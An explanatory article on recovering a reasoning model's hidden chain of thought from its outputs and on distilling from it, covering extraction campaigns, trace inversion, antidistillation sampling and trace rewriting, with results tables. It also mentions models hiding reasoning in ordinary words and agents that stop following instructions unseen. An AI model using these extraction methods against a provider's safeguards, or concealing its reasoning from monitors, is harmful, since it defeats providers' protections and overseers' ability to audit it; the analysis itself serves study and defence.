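# Inferring a model's reasoning from its final outputs, and learning from answers without the steps between

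## Traces, answers and what a learner is shown

A reasoning model is a language model that generates working, called the trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. The final output is what the user sees after the trace, and it may be a bare answer or a written-out solution. Since late 2024, most commercial providers have shown users the final output and at most a short summary of the trace. Outsiders who want to know how the model reached its answer, or to train another model to do the same, have to work from what the provider shows. The practical questions are how much they can recover and what they lose without the full trace. In learning theory, the more abstract question is when a learner can pick up a multi-step procedure from questions and answers alone, and when it needs the steps.

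A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network takes in all the tokens so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The software draws one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The trace is the run of tokens that this loop produces between the question and the answer. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) gives the example "Which is larger, 8.9 or 8.10?", which earlier systems such as GPT-4 might get wrong if they answered at once. A model that first writes a few lines converting 8.9 to 8.90 and then comparing the two numbers digit by digit arrives at 8.9. The trace serves as scratch paper as well as a record, because every token becomes input to the later ones and the model can use "8.90" once it has written it.

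Those few lines are also valuable to anyone building a rival model, because they can be used for distillation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes distillation in its *Issue Brief* (2026) as one model, the student, acquiring the capabilities of another, the teacher, by training on its outputs. A company that distills its own model can also use the teacher's internal activations or the probabilities it assigns to each token, while an outsider usually has only the text the model returns. The dispute over distillation concerns its use on other companies' models. Leading labs routinely distill their own to make smaller, cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes.

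### How the trace went out of sight

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning trace from the model's release. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of 12 September, reported that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, with one attempt per problem. GPT-4o, which had no such trace, averaged 12%. OpenAI credited reinforcement learning, which taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break tricky steps into simpler ones and change approach when one was failing.

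The same post briefly explains why users would not see the trace. Its main argument is about monitoring. A developer can read the trace for signs of, say, an attempt to manipulate the user, but only if nobody has trained the model to make the trace presentable. OpenAI did not want to show customers a trace without that training. The post also lists user experience and competitive advantage as factors, without elaborating. OpenAI conceded that the decision had disadvantages, and said it would try to make up for them by teaching the model to reproduce useful ideas from the trace in the answer. This is a bigger concession than it looks, because it moves some of the trace's content into the answer, which outsiders can see.

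In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison found it frustrating to pay for tokens he could not read. OpenAI still charges for these hidden tokens, which also take up space in the model's context window, according to its developer guide, *Reasoning models*. Anthropic also moved towards hiding its models' reasoning, in stages. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* describes an interface that returns a summary of the full trace, and gives "preventing misuse" as the reason. For Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic leaves out the summary too unless the developer asks for it.

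Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the main exception, because whoever runs the model sees every token. OpenAI has released one, gpt-oss. Its guide *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains what developers should do with the model's raw traces, and adds that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer access to raw traces for now.

By 2026 the stated reasons had shifted towards preventing imitation. In February Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* argued for guarding what it calls protected reasoning because the trace can hold information that the final answer leaves out and can help others reproduce the model's capabilities. In October Anthropic's *Strengthening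 our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) emphasized safety, arguing that labs have in practice released distilled models without safeguards to match their abilities.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* followed on 20 November. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), describes the changes for developers. With GPT-6.2, the interface ties each trace to the conversation that produced it and discards the trace if anyone alters an earlier message. New usage policies, which took effect the same day, forbid any attempt to extract protected reasoning.

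Some users and researchers think users lose too much when a model's reasoning trace is hidden or summarized. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that people who run automated processes need the trace because it is often the first sign that something is going wrong. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) objects that summaries deprive users of useful intermediate information, and proposes rewording the trace instead of shortening it. O'Shei and OpenAI, in its original argument for hiding the trace, both treat the trace as a good place to catch misbehaviour, but they disagree about who should be able to see it.

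### The trace as a hidden variable

Write $x$ for the question, $z$ for the trace and $y$ for the final output. The token-by-token loop gives each possible trace a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(z\mid x)=\prod_t p(z_t\mid x,z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})$$

After the trace, the model produces the output with probability $p(y\mid x,z)$. Someone who sees only $x$ and $y$ is looking at the result of adding up over every trace that might have come between:

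$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

Statisticians call $z$ a hidden, or latent, variable. Guessing the trace from the output means turning the formula round with Bayes' rule, which gives the posterior, the probability of each trace once the output is known:

$$p(z\mid x,y)=\frac{p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)}{p(y\mid x)}\;\propto\; p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model asked "What is 15 × 12?" can generate only three traces. One valid trace splits the 12 into 10 and 2, and another doubles the 15 and halves the 12. The third trace is invalid because it multiplies by 10 and then adds 2. Each trace stops just before the result, so the model can still make a mistake in the final step after a valid trace.

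| Trace | Probability of the trace | Probability of answering 180 after it | Product | Posterior, given the answer 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 10 = 150 and 15 × 2 = 30, so add them | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| 15 × 12 is the same as 30 × 6 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 15 × 10 = 150, so add 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.84, which is the model's overall chance of answering 180. Dividing each product by 0.84 gives the last column. Seeing the answer rules out the blunder but barely changes the odds between the two valid routes, which go from 2:1 to roughly 2.1:1. Correct routes all make the same result likely, so their relative odds after seeing it come almost entirely from $p(z\mid x)$, the model's habits.

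A fuller output changes this. Suppose the user sees "150 + 30 = 180", a line the model writes 80% of the time after splitting and 5% of the time after doubling and halving. The two products are now 0.48 and 0.015, and the posterior for splitting rises to 97%. In the other 3% of cases, the written solution describes a method that the trace did not use. A summary is one more piece of evidence, and its likelihood is multiplied in the same way. So inferring the trace from a single number is a very different problem from inferring it from a page of worked solution.

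The real problem is harder than the toy one for two reasons. Actual traces run to thousands of tokens, so nobody can list all the possible traces and compute the sum; in practice people draw samples. The formula also requires the teacher's own probabilities, which an outsider doesn't have. They must substitute another model's, as trace inversion does by training a model to write a plausible trace from the question and the output. Anthropic describes a shortcut in which some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude itself to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. Such a prompt requests a sample from something like the posterior, using the probabilities of Claude, the teacher here, instead of a substitute's.

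Theorists often simplify by removing the randomness. In the model that Altabaa and colleagues use, each candidate procedure turns a question into exactly one trace and one answer, with $z_t=f(x,z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})$. If the procedure is known, the question determines the trace, so there is nothing to infer. The learner is uncertain only about which procedure it faces, and a trace helps by ruling out candidates that reach the same answer by different steps.

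### What the learner trains on

The standard way to distill from text is supervised fine-tuning. The trainer takes an existing model, feeds it examples of a prompt with the desired continuation, and adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ so that the continuation becomes more probable. With full-trace data (question, trace and output) the quantity to reduce is

$$-\log p_\theta(z\mid x)-\log p_\theta(y\mid x,z)$$

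so the student gets a target at every token of the working. With answer-only data the first term disappears, and the student learns to produce $y$ directly after $x$. On "15 × 12" that means a target of one or two tokens, and no practice at all in generating the lines that would make the answer easy. The final test is the same either way. Altabaa and colleagues make a point of this mismatch: the training signal includes errors in the trace, while the test counts only errors in the final answer.

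Reinforcement learning on checkable answers dispenses with a teacher's text. The model generates its own trace and answer, a program compares the answer with the known correct one, $y^*$, and the trainer makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is

$$\sum_z p_\theta(z\mid x)\,p_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)=p_\theta(y^*\mid x)$$

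which is the same sum over hidden traces as before, now with the learner's own traces in it. Answer-only data therefore means one thing to a student that copies answers and something quite different to a student that searches for routes to them. The weakness is at the start. A model that succeeds on 84% of attempts has plenty of successes to reinforce, whereas one that succeeds once in a million will mostly see zeros.

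A reward of this kind is outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on the final answer. Process supervision gives feedback on each step of the trace. A trace that isn't in the table might put 15 × 10 at 160 and 15 × 2 at 20, then add them to get 180. Outcome supervision would give it full marks because the two errors cancel, while process supervision would mark the first line wrong. Process supervision also helps more with the error in the table, because it can approve "15 × 10 = 150" and locate the fault in the next line, where outcome supervision would only mark 152 as incorrect. However, it requires a person or another program to judge every step.

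### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Claims that an outsider can or cannot "recover the reasoning" tend to slide between three different aims.

One aim is to recover the text of the trace, meaning the tokens that the teacher generated or something close to them. Success is measured by overlap with the real trace. This is hard to achieve even in the toy example, because the table gives each route a single line, while a real model could word the same route in thousands of ways. The campaign that OpenAI reported in September had this aim, but its operators manipulated the model's interactions until protected reasoning came out, so they didn't need to infer it from answers.

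Another aim is to recover the skill. The student is then judged by how well it answers new questions, such as 17 × 14, and it doesn't matter whether it splits numbers where the teacher doubled and halved. A synthesized trace could be excellent teaching material even if it resembles nothing the teacher generated. An outsider might extract a handful of real traces word for word but have far too few to train on.

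The remaining aim is to know what computation produced the answer. This is a question about cause and effect inside the network, and even the true trace may not settle it. A model might have memorised that 15 × 12 is 180 and then generated working that played no part in reaching the answer. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that models under some training regimes come to use ordinary words such as "wait" as private signals. These problems matter to a user who wants the trace to audit the model, though a company worried about imitation can ignore them.

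Most of the dispute over hidden traces concerns the skill, and there are three main positions. OpenAI and Anthropic hold that real traces teach a student more than outputs and summaries can, so withholding them slows imitation. Researchers who work on trace inversion hold that the question, the output and perhaps a summary are enough to rebuild a trace worth training on. Others hold that a learner with checkable answers doesn't need the teacher's trace, because it can work out its own steps by trial and error. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) come close to this last view in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They find that attacks using data easily available from current interfaces, followed by reinforcement learning, improve a student's reasoning as much as attacks that extract the full hidden traces, but their students still start from approximate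 traces.

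## The case that withholding the trace slows imitation

The argument for withholding traces is mostly about time and money. Anthropic wrote in October that distillation lets a company imitate frontier capabilities for a fraction of the original development time and cost. An imitator without the exact trace has to spend more on data and training, or accept a weaker student model.

A trace shows the approaches the model tried and dropped as well as the one that worked. A student that never sees the teacher correct a mistake gets no practice at correcting its own. A summary might mention that the model changed course but omit the calculation that prompted the change. The Frontier Model Forum, which counts chain-of-thought distillation among the most urgent threats of its kind, notes that a student's abilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs the imitator can obtain. A single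 trace can hold thousands of tokens of guidance, so withholding traces reduces how much training material an imitator gets from each fraudulent account. Altabaa and colleagues formalize part of this argument in theorems about how many examples a learner needs.

Imitators seem to agree with the labs about what is valuable. The three campaigns that Anthropic described in February all targeted agentic reasoning, tool use and coding, and DeepSeek's campaign sought reasoning across many kinds of task in more than 150,000 exchanges. In the campaign that OpenAI disclosed in September, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July alone, according to 日本時事新聞, though that figure counts attempts, not successes. The operators could already see answers and summaries, so they presumably thought the traces were worth the extra trouble. They could have been wrong, and training student models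 on both kinds of data gives better evidence.

### OpenAI's test of traces against summaries

OpenAI tested this by training two copies of the same model, one on the user-visible summaries of a teacher model's reasoning and the other on the full traces. It published the results on 20 November. The teacher was an Astra-class model, from OpenAI's top tier, working on coding and defensive cybersecurity tasks. Both students then went through a small amount of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

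OpenAI tested the students on two cybersecurity benchmarks, SEC-bench Pro and ExploitBench. The latter measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in browsers and other software. 日本時事新聞 gives the scores for the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens by a weighted count of output:

| Test | Stage | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
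| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The student trained on full traces scores higher in every row, and because both students began as the same model, a difference in starting ability can't explain the lead. The gap is most striking on SEC-bench Pro before reinforcement learning, where training on summaries had barely improved the student's score. Reinforcement learning then cut that gap from 11.8 points to 7.8, but on ExploitBench the gap grew from 6.4 points to 9.8.

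However, the table also shows that on both tests, the student with summaries scored higher after reinforcement learning than the student with full traces had scored before it. For these students, a light round of further training therefore helped more than access to the exact traces, though an imitator would still want both if possible.

The advantage also depends on letting the students reason at length. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that it persisted after reinforcement learning at higher inference budgets but reversed at low ones. With about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench and the student trained on full traces scored 13.6%. One plausible explanation is that a student picks up the length of its teacher's reasoning along with its methods, so the one trained on long traces ran out of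 tokens before finishing.

OpenAI concluded that a large supply of exact traces can teach skills that go beyond the work the traces came from, even if that work was authorized, so it presents the result as a safety finding. The teacher had been doing defensive work, and the student became better at exploiting software. OpenAI says it will continue the research with other student models and training procedures, which seems necessary because these results all come from one starting model.

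A bigger gap in the evidence is that OpenAI compared exact traces only with summaries. An imitator could first expand the summaries into synthesized traces and train a student on those, which the experiment didn't test. The result supports the claim that traces work better than summaries, but not the broader claim that they work better than anything an outsider could make from summaries.

### How much a shortened trace keeps

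Researchers can shorten an open-weight teacher's traces themselves and measure what the student loses. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) did this in *Compress-Distill* with two teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B. Each teacher answered questions in mathematics, science, medicine and everyday reasoning, most of them multiple-choice, and the researchers kept about 280,000 traces per teacher that ended in the right answer. Two other models, Llama-3.3-70B and Ministral-3-14B, then rewrote every trace, instructed to shorten it but keep the essential logical steps, the key insights and the answer. The rewritten traces averaged between 8.6% and 21% of the original length.

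The students were four models with 0.8 billion to 20 billion parameters. The full traces gave the highest accuracy in all 14 combinations of teacher, student and training method. The compressed traces kept up to 96% of that accuracy. They also made training 2 to 7.6 times faster and the students' own reasoning 3 to 19 times shorter, so an imitator with a small budget might prefer them.

Compression seems to lose little accuracy, given the 96% figure, but a student that trains only on answers, with no text from a teacher, can also keep a large share of it. The table shows overall accuracy with the Qwen teacher and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged.

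| Student | Answers only | Compressed by Ministral | Compressed by Llama | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 39.0% | 50.0% | 50.6% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0% | 62.1% | 62.0% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 78.1% | 81.5% | 83.0% | 86.2% |

Training the 9B student on answers alone already gives 91% of the accuracy that full traces give, so a fairer measure of compressed traces is how much of the accuracy gap between answers alone and full traces they close. With the better compressor, they close 60% of the gap for the 9B student, 46% for the Llama student and 84% for the smallest student. By this measure, a good summary provides much of the full trace's benefit, but withholding the full trace still leaves the student less accurate.

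When Griot and colleagues updated all of a student's parameters instead, answer-only training became unstable. The 9B student's score fell to 55.0%, and on nearly every question it kept generating until it hit the length limit. Because the score reflects this failure to stop as well as any weakness in reasoning, the LoRA runs are better evidence of what a student can learn from answers alone.

The researchers also tested whether the compressed traces worked simply because they were short. They cut each full Qwen trace off at the length of Ministral's compressed version and trained students on the truncated traces. The Llama student, and the smallest student under LoRA, did clearly worse with the truncated traces than with the compressed ones, while the larger students did about as well with either. So the choice of what to keep can matter a good deal, particularly for a weak student.

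OpenAI's student trained with summaries kept less than these students did. After reinforcement learning, it had 73% of the other student's score on ExploitBench and 80% on SEC-bench Pro. It is hard to tell whether it kept less because the tasks were very different or because a provider has no reason to write summaries that preserve every essential step. Provider summaries can still be useful to a student. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) raised a small model's score from 7% to 48% on AppWorld, a benchmark for agents, using only the visible outputs and summaries of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

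*Compress-Distill* also offers some support for the explanation that students copy the length of their teacher's traces. Students trained on full traces hit the 8,192-token limit on 0.6% to 15.4% of questions, while the 8B and 9B students trained on compressed traces hit it on 1% or less. The students trained on full traces still did better overall at that limit, but the questions were mostly short, and a tight budget would presumably hurt more on a long security task.

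### Keeping the trace hidden

Withholding the trace can slow imitation only if the trace stays hidden. Mascellino (2026) reports in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* that real traces have also leaked through security flaws. Such leaks expose the trace directly, so nobody has to infer it from the model's outputs.

OpenAI and Anthropic both say their defences have improved a lot this year. OpenAI set six attacker models to extract protected reasoning, giving them only what an outside user can see and letting them adapt to the replies. On average, they obtained the reasoning behind an earlier question in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For the question in progress, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Anthropic cites early evidence that its measures have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%.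 These figures measure how much gets out, but how far the defences slow a rival also depends on how much the rival needs.

### Showing a trace that teaches badly

A provider could also leave the trace visible but make it poor training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) does this during generation, by biasing the teacher's choice of each token towards those that would harm a student model trained on them.

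The provider doesn't know which model the imitator will train, so it uses a stand-in, the proxy student, with parameters $\theta_P$. Let $\ell(\theta_P)$ be the proxy's loss on some benchmark, a number that rises as the proxy gets worse. For the text so far, $h$, and a candidate next token, $v$, the method needs to know how much the loss would rise if the proxy took one small training step, of size $\eta$, on that token:

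$$\Delta(v\mid h)=\ell\big(\theta_P+\eta\,\nabla\log p_P(v\mid h)\big)-\ell(\theta_P)\;\approx\;\eta\,\big\langle\nabla\ell(\theta_P),\,\nabla\log p_P(v\mid h)\big\rangle$$

Computed directly, this would take a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary at every step of the trace. But the inner product on the right is symmetrical, and it can also be read as the rate at which the token's log probability changes when the proxy moves in the direction $g=\nabla\ell(\theta_P)$, which makes it worse at the benchmark. The provider can therefore compute $g$ once, store two copies of the proxy, nudged a small distance $\epsilon$ each way along $g$, and compare their predictions:

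$$\hat\Delta(v\mid h)=\frac{\log p(v\mid h;\theta_P+\epsilon g)-\log p(v\mid h;\theta_P-\epsilon g)}{2\epsilon}$$

A token that the worsened copy finds more likely than the improved copy does is a harmful one to learn from. The teacher, with its own probabilities $p_T$, then draws its next token from

$$q(v\mid h)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p_T(v\mid h)+\lambda\,\hat\Delta(v\mid h)\Big)$$

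Here $\tau$ is the temperature, and raising it makes unlikely tokens more common, while $\lambda$ sets the strength of the method's adjustment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\tau=1$ and the teacher gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If $\lambda\hat\Delta$ is 0 for the first and 0.7 for the second, the probabilities become about 0.43 and 0.57, so the teacher becomes more likely to choose the second, harmful token. The teacher can remain accurate because both tokens were reasonable continuations.

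Antidistillation sampling lowers the teacher's accuracy as well as the student's. In the researchers' example on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the teacher started at 72% and ordinary distillation brought the student to 52%. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher lost about 4 points and the student scored as low as 40%. When a higher temperature reduced the teacher's score by the same amount, the student stayed at about 52%, so noise in the traces doesn't explain the student's lower score. The proxy model came from the Qwen family and the student in the main experiments was a Llama model, so the provider doesn't need to guess the imitator's model correctly.

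Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, object that antidistillation sampling often produces unnatural or incoherent text at the settings where it works. They let the teacher finish and then have a second model rewrite the response. If $S$ is a student that learned from the original responses, $S_R$ one that learned from the rewritten ones, $T$ the teacher and $T_R$ the teacher with its responses rewritten, the aim is

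$$\mathrm{Acc}(S)-\mathrm{Acc}(S_R)>\delta,\qquad \mathrm{Acc}(T)-\mathrm{Acc}(T_R)\le\epsilon$$

with $\delta$ large and $\epsilon$, here an allowance for lost accuracy, small. The rewritten response must also keep the correct answer and still make sense, which rules out padding it with junk that an imitator could filter out.

The simplest version tells the second model in plain language what the rewriting should achieve. In a stronger version, another language model proposes new instructions, the researchers score each one by how far it lowers the accuracy of some proxy students, and the proposer tries again using the scores. This reduced student accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy held steady or often improved. Stronger students lost more accuracy, which helps a provider mainly worried about a capable rival. This may be because stronger students were better at learning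 the corrupted patterns.

Both methods target students that learn to copy text through supervised fine-tuning. Javaheri and colleagues report that distillation defences break easily once a student is then trained with reinforcement learning.

### What users lose

A rewritten trace is a problem for anyone who reads it to check on the model. With antidistillation sampling, the user at least sees the tokens the model went on to use, even if some are odd. With rewriting, the user reads a different text from the one the model produced before answering, and that text is designed to be a bad guide to solving the problem. It could still be a pleasant explanation of the answer, but it would be a poor basis for an audit.

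Hiding the trace avoids that particular deception but also removes the check altogether. O'Shei, who wants traces for supervising automated work, concedes that they aren't always reliable. But he objects that without them a faulty process runs longer before anyone notices, even when the intermediate steps would have shown that the agent had stopped following instructions. In production, O'Shei argues, that delay can determine whether someone stops a destructive action or has to clean up after it.

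Providers reply that the developer can monitor the raw trace, which was OpenAI's original argument, and that copying also removes checks, since a copy may lack the original's safeguards. Anthropic says the Chinese developer Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models.

The second reply is serious if withholding traces slows copying as much as the labs think. The first doesn't fully answer O'Shei's point, because a provider that scans traces for misconduct may not know what a particular customer would regard as going astray, and the customer is usually the one who has to stop the agent. Summaries are the obvious compromise, but the more of the reasoning a summary keeps, the more useful it is to both the customer and a student model.

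The defences also cause problems for developers who have no interest in the trace. When GPT-6.2 discards its reasoning because a developer has shortened or edited an earlier message, it must redo that reasoning, which takes more time and money and can make the answer worse. OpenAI recommends only adding to the end of a conversation, or using its own tool for compressing one. Anthropic has acknowledged that it charges for requests its filters block and that some developers had to change their software, but it puts wrongly blocked requests at under 0.1%. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI's November document gives no such figure.

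## The case that a useful trace can be rebuilt from the output

OpenAI's experiment didn't test an imitator who first expands the summaries back into long traces. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, trained student models on such traces, using a method they call trace inversion. They argue that hiding a model's trace doesn't stop others from copying its reasoning ability.

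Simply asking a language model to fill in the missing reasoning works badly. When Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to reconstruct DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, it wrote traces of about 1,000 tokens, while R1's own averaged about 6,100. After training, Qwen wrote traces of 5,000 tokens or more that overlapped more with R1's wording.

### How trace inversion works

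The imitator starts with a surrogate, an open model whose traces anyone can read. The surrogate answers thousands of public questions, producing a trace and a final output for each. If the teacher's provider shows summaries of its traces, another model shortens each surrogate trace into roughly the same kind of summary. The imitator then trains the inversion model to write the trace from the question, the final output and any summary.

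In the second stage, the imitator asks the teacher new questions, and the inversion model generates a trace for each output. The student then trains on the questions, the synthesized traces and the teacher's outputs, just as it would with real traces.

Write $x'$, $z'$, $y'$ and $s'$ for the surrogate's question, trace, output and summary. The inversion model $I$ learns by reducing

$$\mathcal L(I)=\mathbb E\big[-\log p_I(z'\mid x',y',s')\big]$$

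Without summaries, $s'$ drops out and the imitator trains a separate model. A standard identity splits this loss into two parts:

$$\mathcal L(I)=H(z'\mid x',y',s')+\mathbb E\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\rm sur}(\cdot\mid x',y',s')\,\big\|\,p_I(\cdot\mid x',y',s')\big)\Big]$$

$H$ is the uncertainty about the surrogate's trace that remains once the other three are known, and training can't reduce it. The KL term measures how far the inversion model's distribution over traces is from the surrogate's, and is zero only when they match. A perfect inversion model would therefore have the surrogate's posterior, which follows from Bayes' rule as in the toy example, but with the surrogate's habits in place of the teacher's. Given "150 + 30 = 180", it would write out a trace that splits 12 into 10 and 2, in the surrogate's style.

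A weak surrogate might be enough because the teacher's output already contains the solution, often with its main equations, and a summary gives some idea of the order in which the teacher worked. Filling in the steps between two known lines of algebra is usually easier than finding the second line. The surrogate's traces only have to show how a short solution expands into long working, with restatements, checks and changes of approach.

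The argument is weaker when the hard step appears in neither the output nor the summary. The inversion model must then find that step itself, and a small model may well write something plausible but wrong. If the surrogate is much weaker than the teacher, the inversion model will also have seen few outputs as good as the teacher's during training.

### What the students gained

Zhang and colleagues used two student models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Qwen model was also the starting point for their inversion models. They tested the students on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems; JEEBench, which draws on India's engineering entrance exam; and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The weak surrogate was R1-Distill, with 1.5 billion parameters.

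One teacher was R1 itself. Its traces are public, so the researchers could withhold them from the inversion model and also train a student on them for comparison. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with R1 as the teacher.

| Student's training data | Qwen: MATH500 | Qwen: JEEBench | Qwen: LiveCodeBench | Llama: MATH500 | Llama: JEEBench | Llama: LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
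| None (untouched student) | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 42.1 | 16.6 | 13.1 |
| R1's outputs | 61.0 | 21.6 | 25.4 | 44.0 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| R1's outputs and summaries | 63.0 | 24.0 | 25.6 | 45.8 | 18.2 | 11.7 |
| Weak surrogate's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 | 22.9 | 48.8 | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| Inverted traces, weak surrogate, no summaries | 66.4 | 29.7 | 26.2 | 44.8 | 16.3 | 9.2 |
| Inverted traces, weak surrogate, summaries | 71.8 | 36.3 | 30.9 | 50.2 | 24.2 | 8.8 |
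| Inverted traces, R1 as surrogate, no summaries | 77.6 | 44.9 | 29.1 | 62.0 | 25.2 | 8.6 |
| R1's real traces | 79.8 | 44.8 | 33.2 | 64.4 | 28.1 | 10.4 |

Zhang and colleagues mostly compare inverted traces with outputs and summaries. By that standard the method does very well. With summaries and the weak surrogate, it adds 8.8 points to Qwen's score on MATH500 and 12.3 on JEEBench. But training Qwen on R1's outputs had made it worse, so some of the gain from inversion only makes up for that decline.

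A fairer test is whether training improves the student's scores. With summaries, Qwen gains 0.6 points on MATH500, 8.0 on JEEBench and 2.0 on LiveCodeBench. Without them, it gains 1.4 on JEEBench but loses 4.8 on MATH500 and 2.7 on LiveCodeBench. Llama gains about 8 points on both MATH500 and JEEBench with summaries, but only 2.7 on MATH500 and nothing on JEEBench without them. Llama's coding gets worse whatever it trains on, including R1's real traces.

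The paper's first version, from March, used GPT-5 mini as the commercial teacher, and the current version, from May, uses GPT-5.4 mini. With GPT-5 mini and the weak surrogate, Qwen scores 73.2% on MATH500 and 31.6% on JEEBench, 2.0 and 3.3 points above the untouched model. On 500 questions, a score near 72% has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of questions alone. The MATH500 gain could easily be chance, and the JEEBench gain, on 515 questions, isn't much more certain.

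The strongest results in the table come from using R1 as its own surrogate. Even without summaries, Qwen trained on the rebuilt traces does about as well on MATH500 and JEEBench as it does when trained on R1's real traces. This shows that inversion can lose very little when the surrogate reasons like the teacher. Zhang and colleagues present this setup as an upper bound. It isn't a realistic attack, because anyone who can train an inversion model on R1's traces can also train the student on them directly.

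Even R1-Distill is related to R1, since DeepSeek made it by training a small Qwen model on R1's outputs, including its traces. The GPT models are therefore the better test of whether inversion works on an unfamiliar teacher.

### Baselines that may be broken

Some of the comparison students score so low that poor reasoning can hardly be the whole explanation. In the March version, training Llama on GPT-5 mini's outputs and summaries cut its LiveCodeBench score from 13.1% to 0.4%. Training it on the outputs alone cut its MATH500 score from 42.1% to 11.6%. Llama more likely stopped putting its answers in a form the grader could read, or often failed to finish, since 10,000 answers from a capable teacher seem unlikely to have destroyed its ability to program or do algebra. Zhang and colleagues suggest that short targets distort the reasoning of students that their developers had already tuned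 carefully, which may also contribute.

Other researchers' results suggest that the damage depends heavily on what the outputs look like. Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, trained the same Qwen student on answers alone. Its MATH500 score dropped from 71.0% to about 25%, but its LiveCodeBench score rose slightly and its score on JEEBench's mathematics questions barely changed. The student may have learned to state results without working, which would hurt it most where it needed several steps to reach an exact answer. A general loss of ability wouldn't produce this pattern.

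In *Stepwise-Querying* (Yu, Wang and Wang, 2026), by contrast, students trained on a teacher's explanations of its answers beat the untouched students in all 16 comparisons. So training on visible outputs doesn't have to harm a student, and a large gap between inverted traces and outputs may be partly due to badly prepared output data.

### How much comes from the teacher

When the surrogate is weak, the teacher's outputs clearly help. R1-Distill's own traces bring Qwen to 19.7% on JEEBench, while traces that the inversion model wrote from R1's outputs and summaries bring it to 36.3%.

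With a strong surrogate, the contribution disappears. In the March version, Zhang and colleagues used R1 as the surrogate for GPT-5 mini and compared the inverted traces with R1's own:

| Student | Test | Traces inverted from GPT-5 mini | R1's own traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | MATH500 | 77.6 | 79.8 |
| Qwen | JEEBench | 42.3 | 44.8 |
| Qwen | LiveCodeBench | 28.9 | 33.2 |
| Llama | MATH500 | 52.4 | 64.4 |
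| Llama | JEEBench | 19.9 | 28.1 |
| Llama | LiveCodeBench | 6.5 | 10.4 |

R1's traces do better in every comparison, so an imitator would have done better to ignore GPT-5 mini and use R1 directly. Zhang and colleagues point out that R1 is about as capable as the teacher, scoring 91.6% on MATH500 and 87.1% on JEEBench, compared with 92.0% and 82.4% for GPT-5 mini. They expect inversion to help more when the teacher is much stronger than any available surrogate. Providers worry most about that case, but Zhang and colleagues' experiments with GPT models don't include it.

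The weak surrogate's own scores are also a problem for the method. R1-Distill, with 1.5 billion parameters, gets 81.4% on MATH500 and 32.6% on JEEBench, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student it helped to train from GPT-5 mini gets 73.2% and 31.6%. After inverting the traces and training on them, the imitator has a larger model that does worse on these tests than the one they started with. With R1 as the teacher and summaries available, the student does overtake the surrogate on JEEBench and LiveCodeBench.

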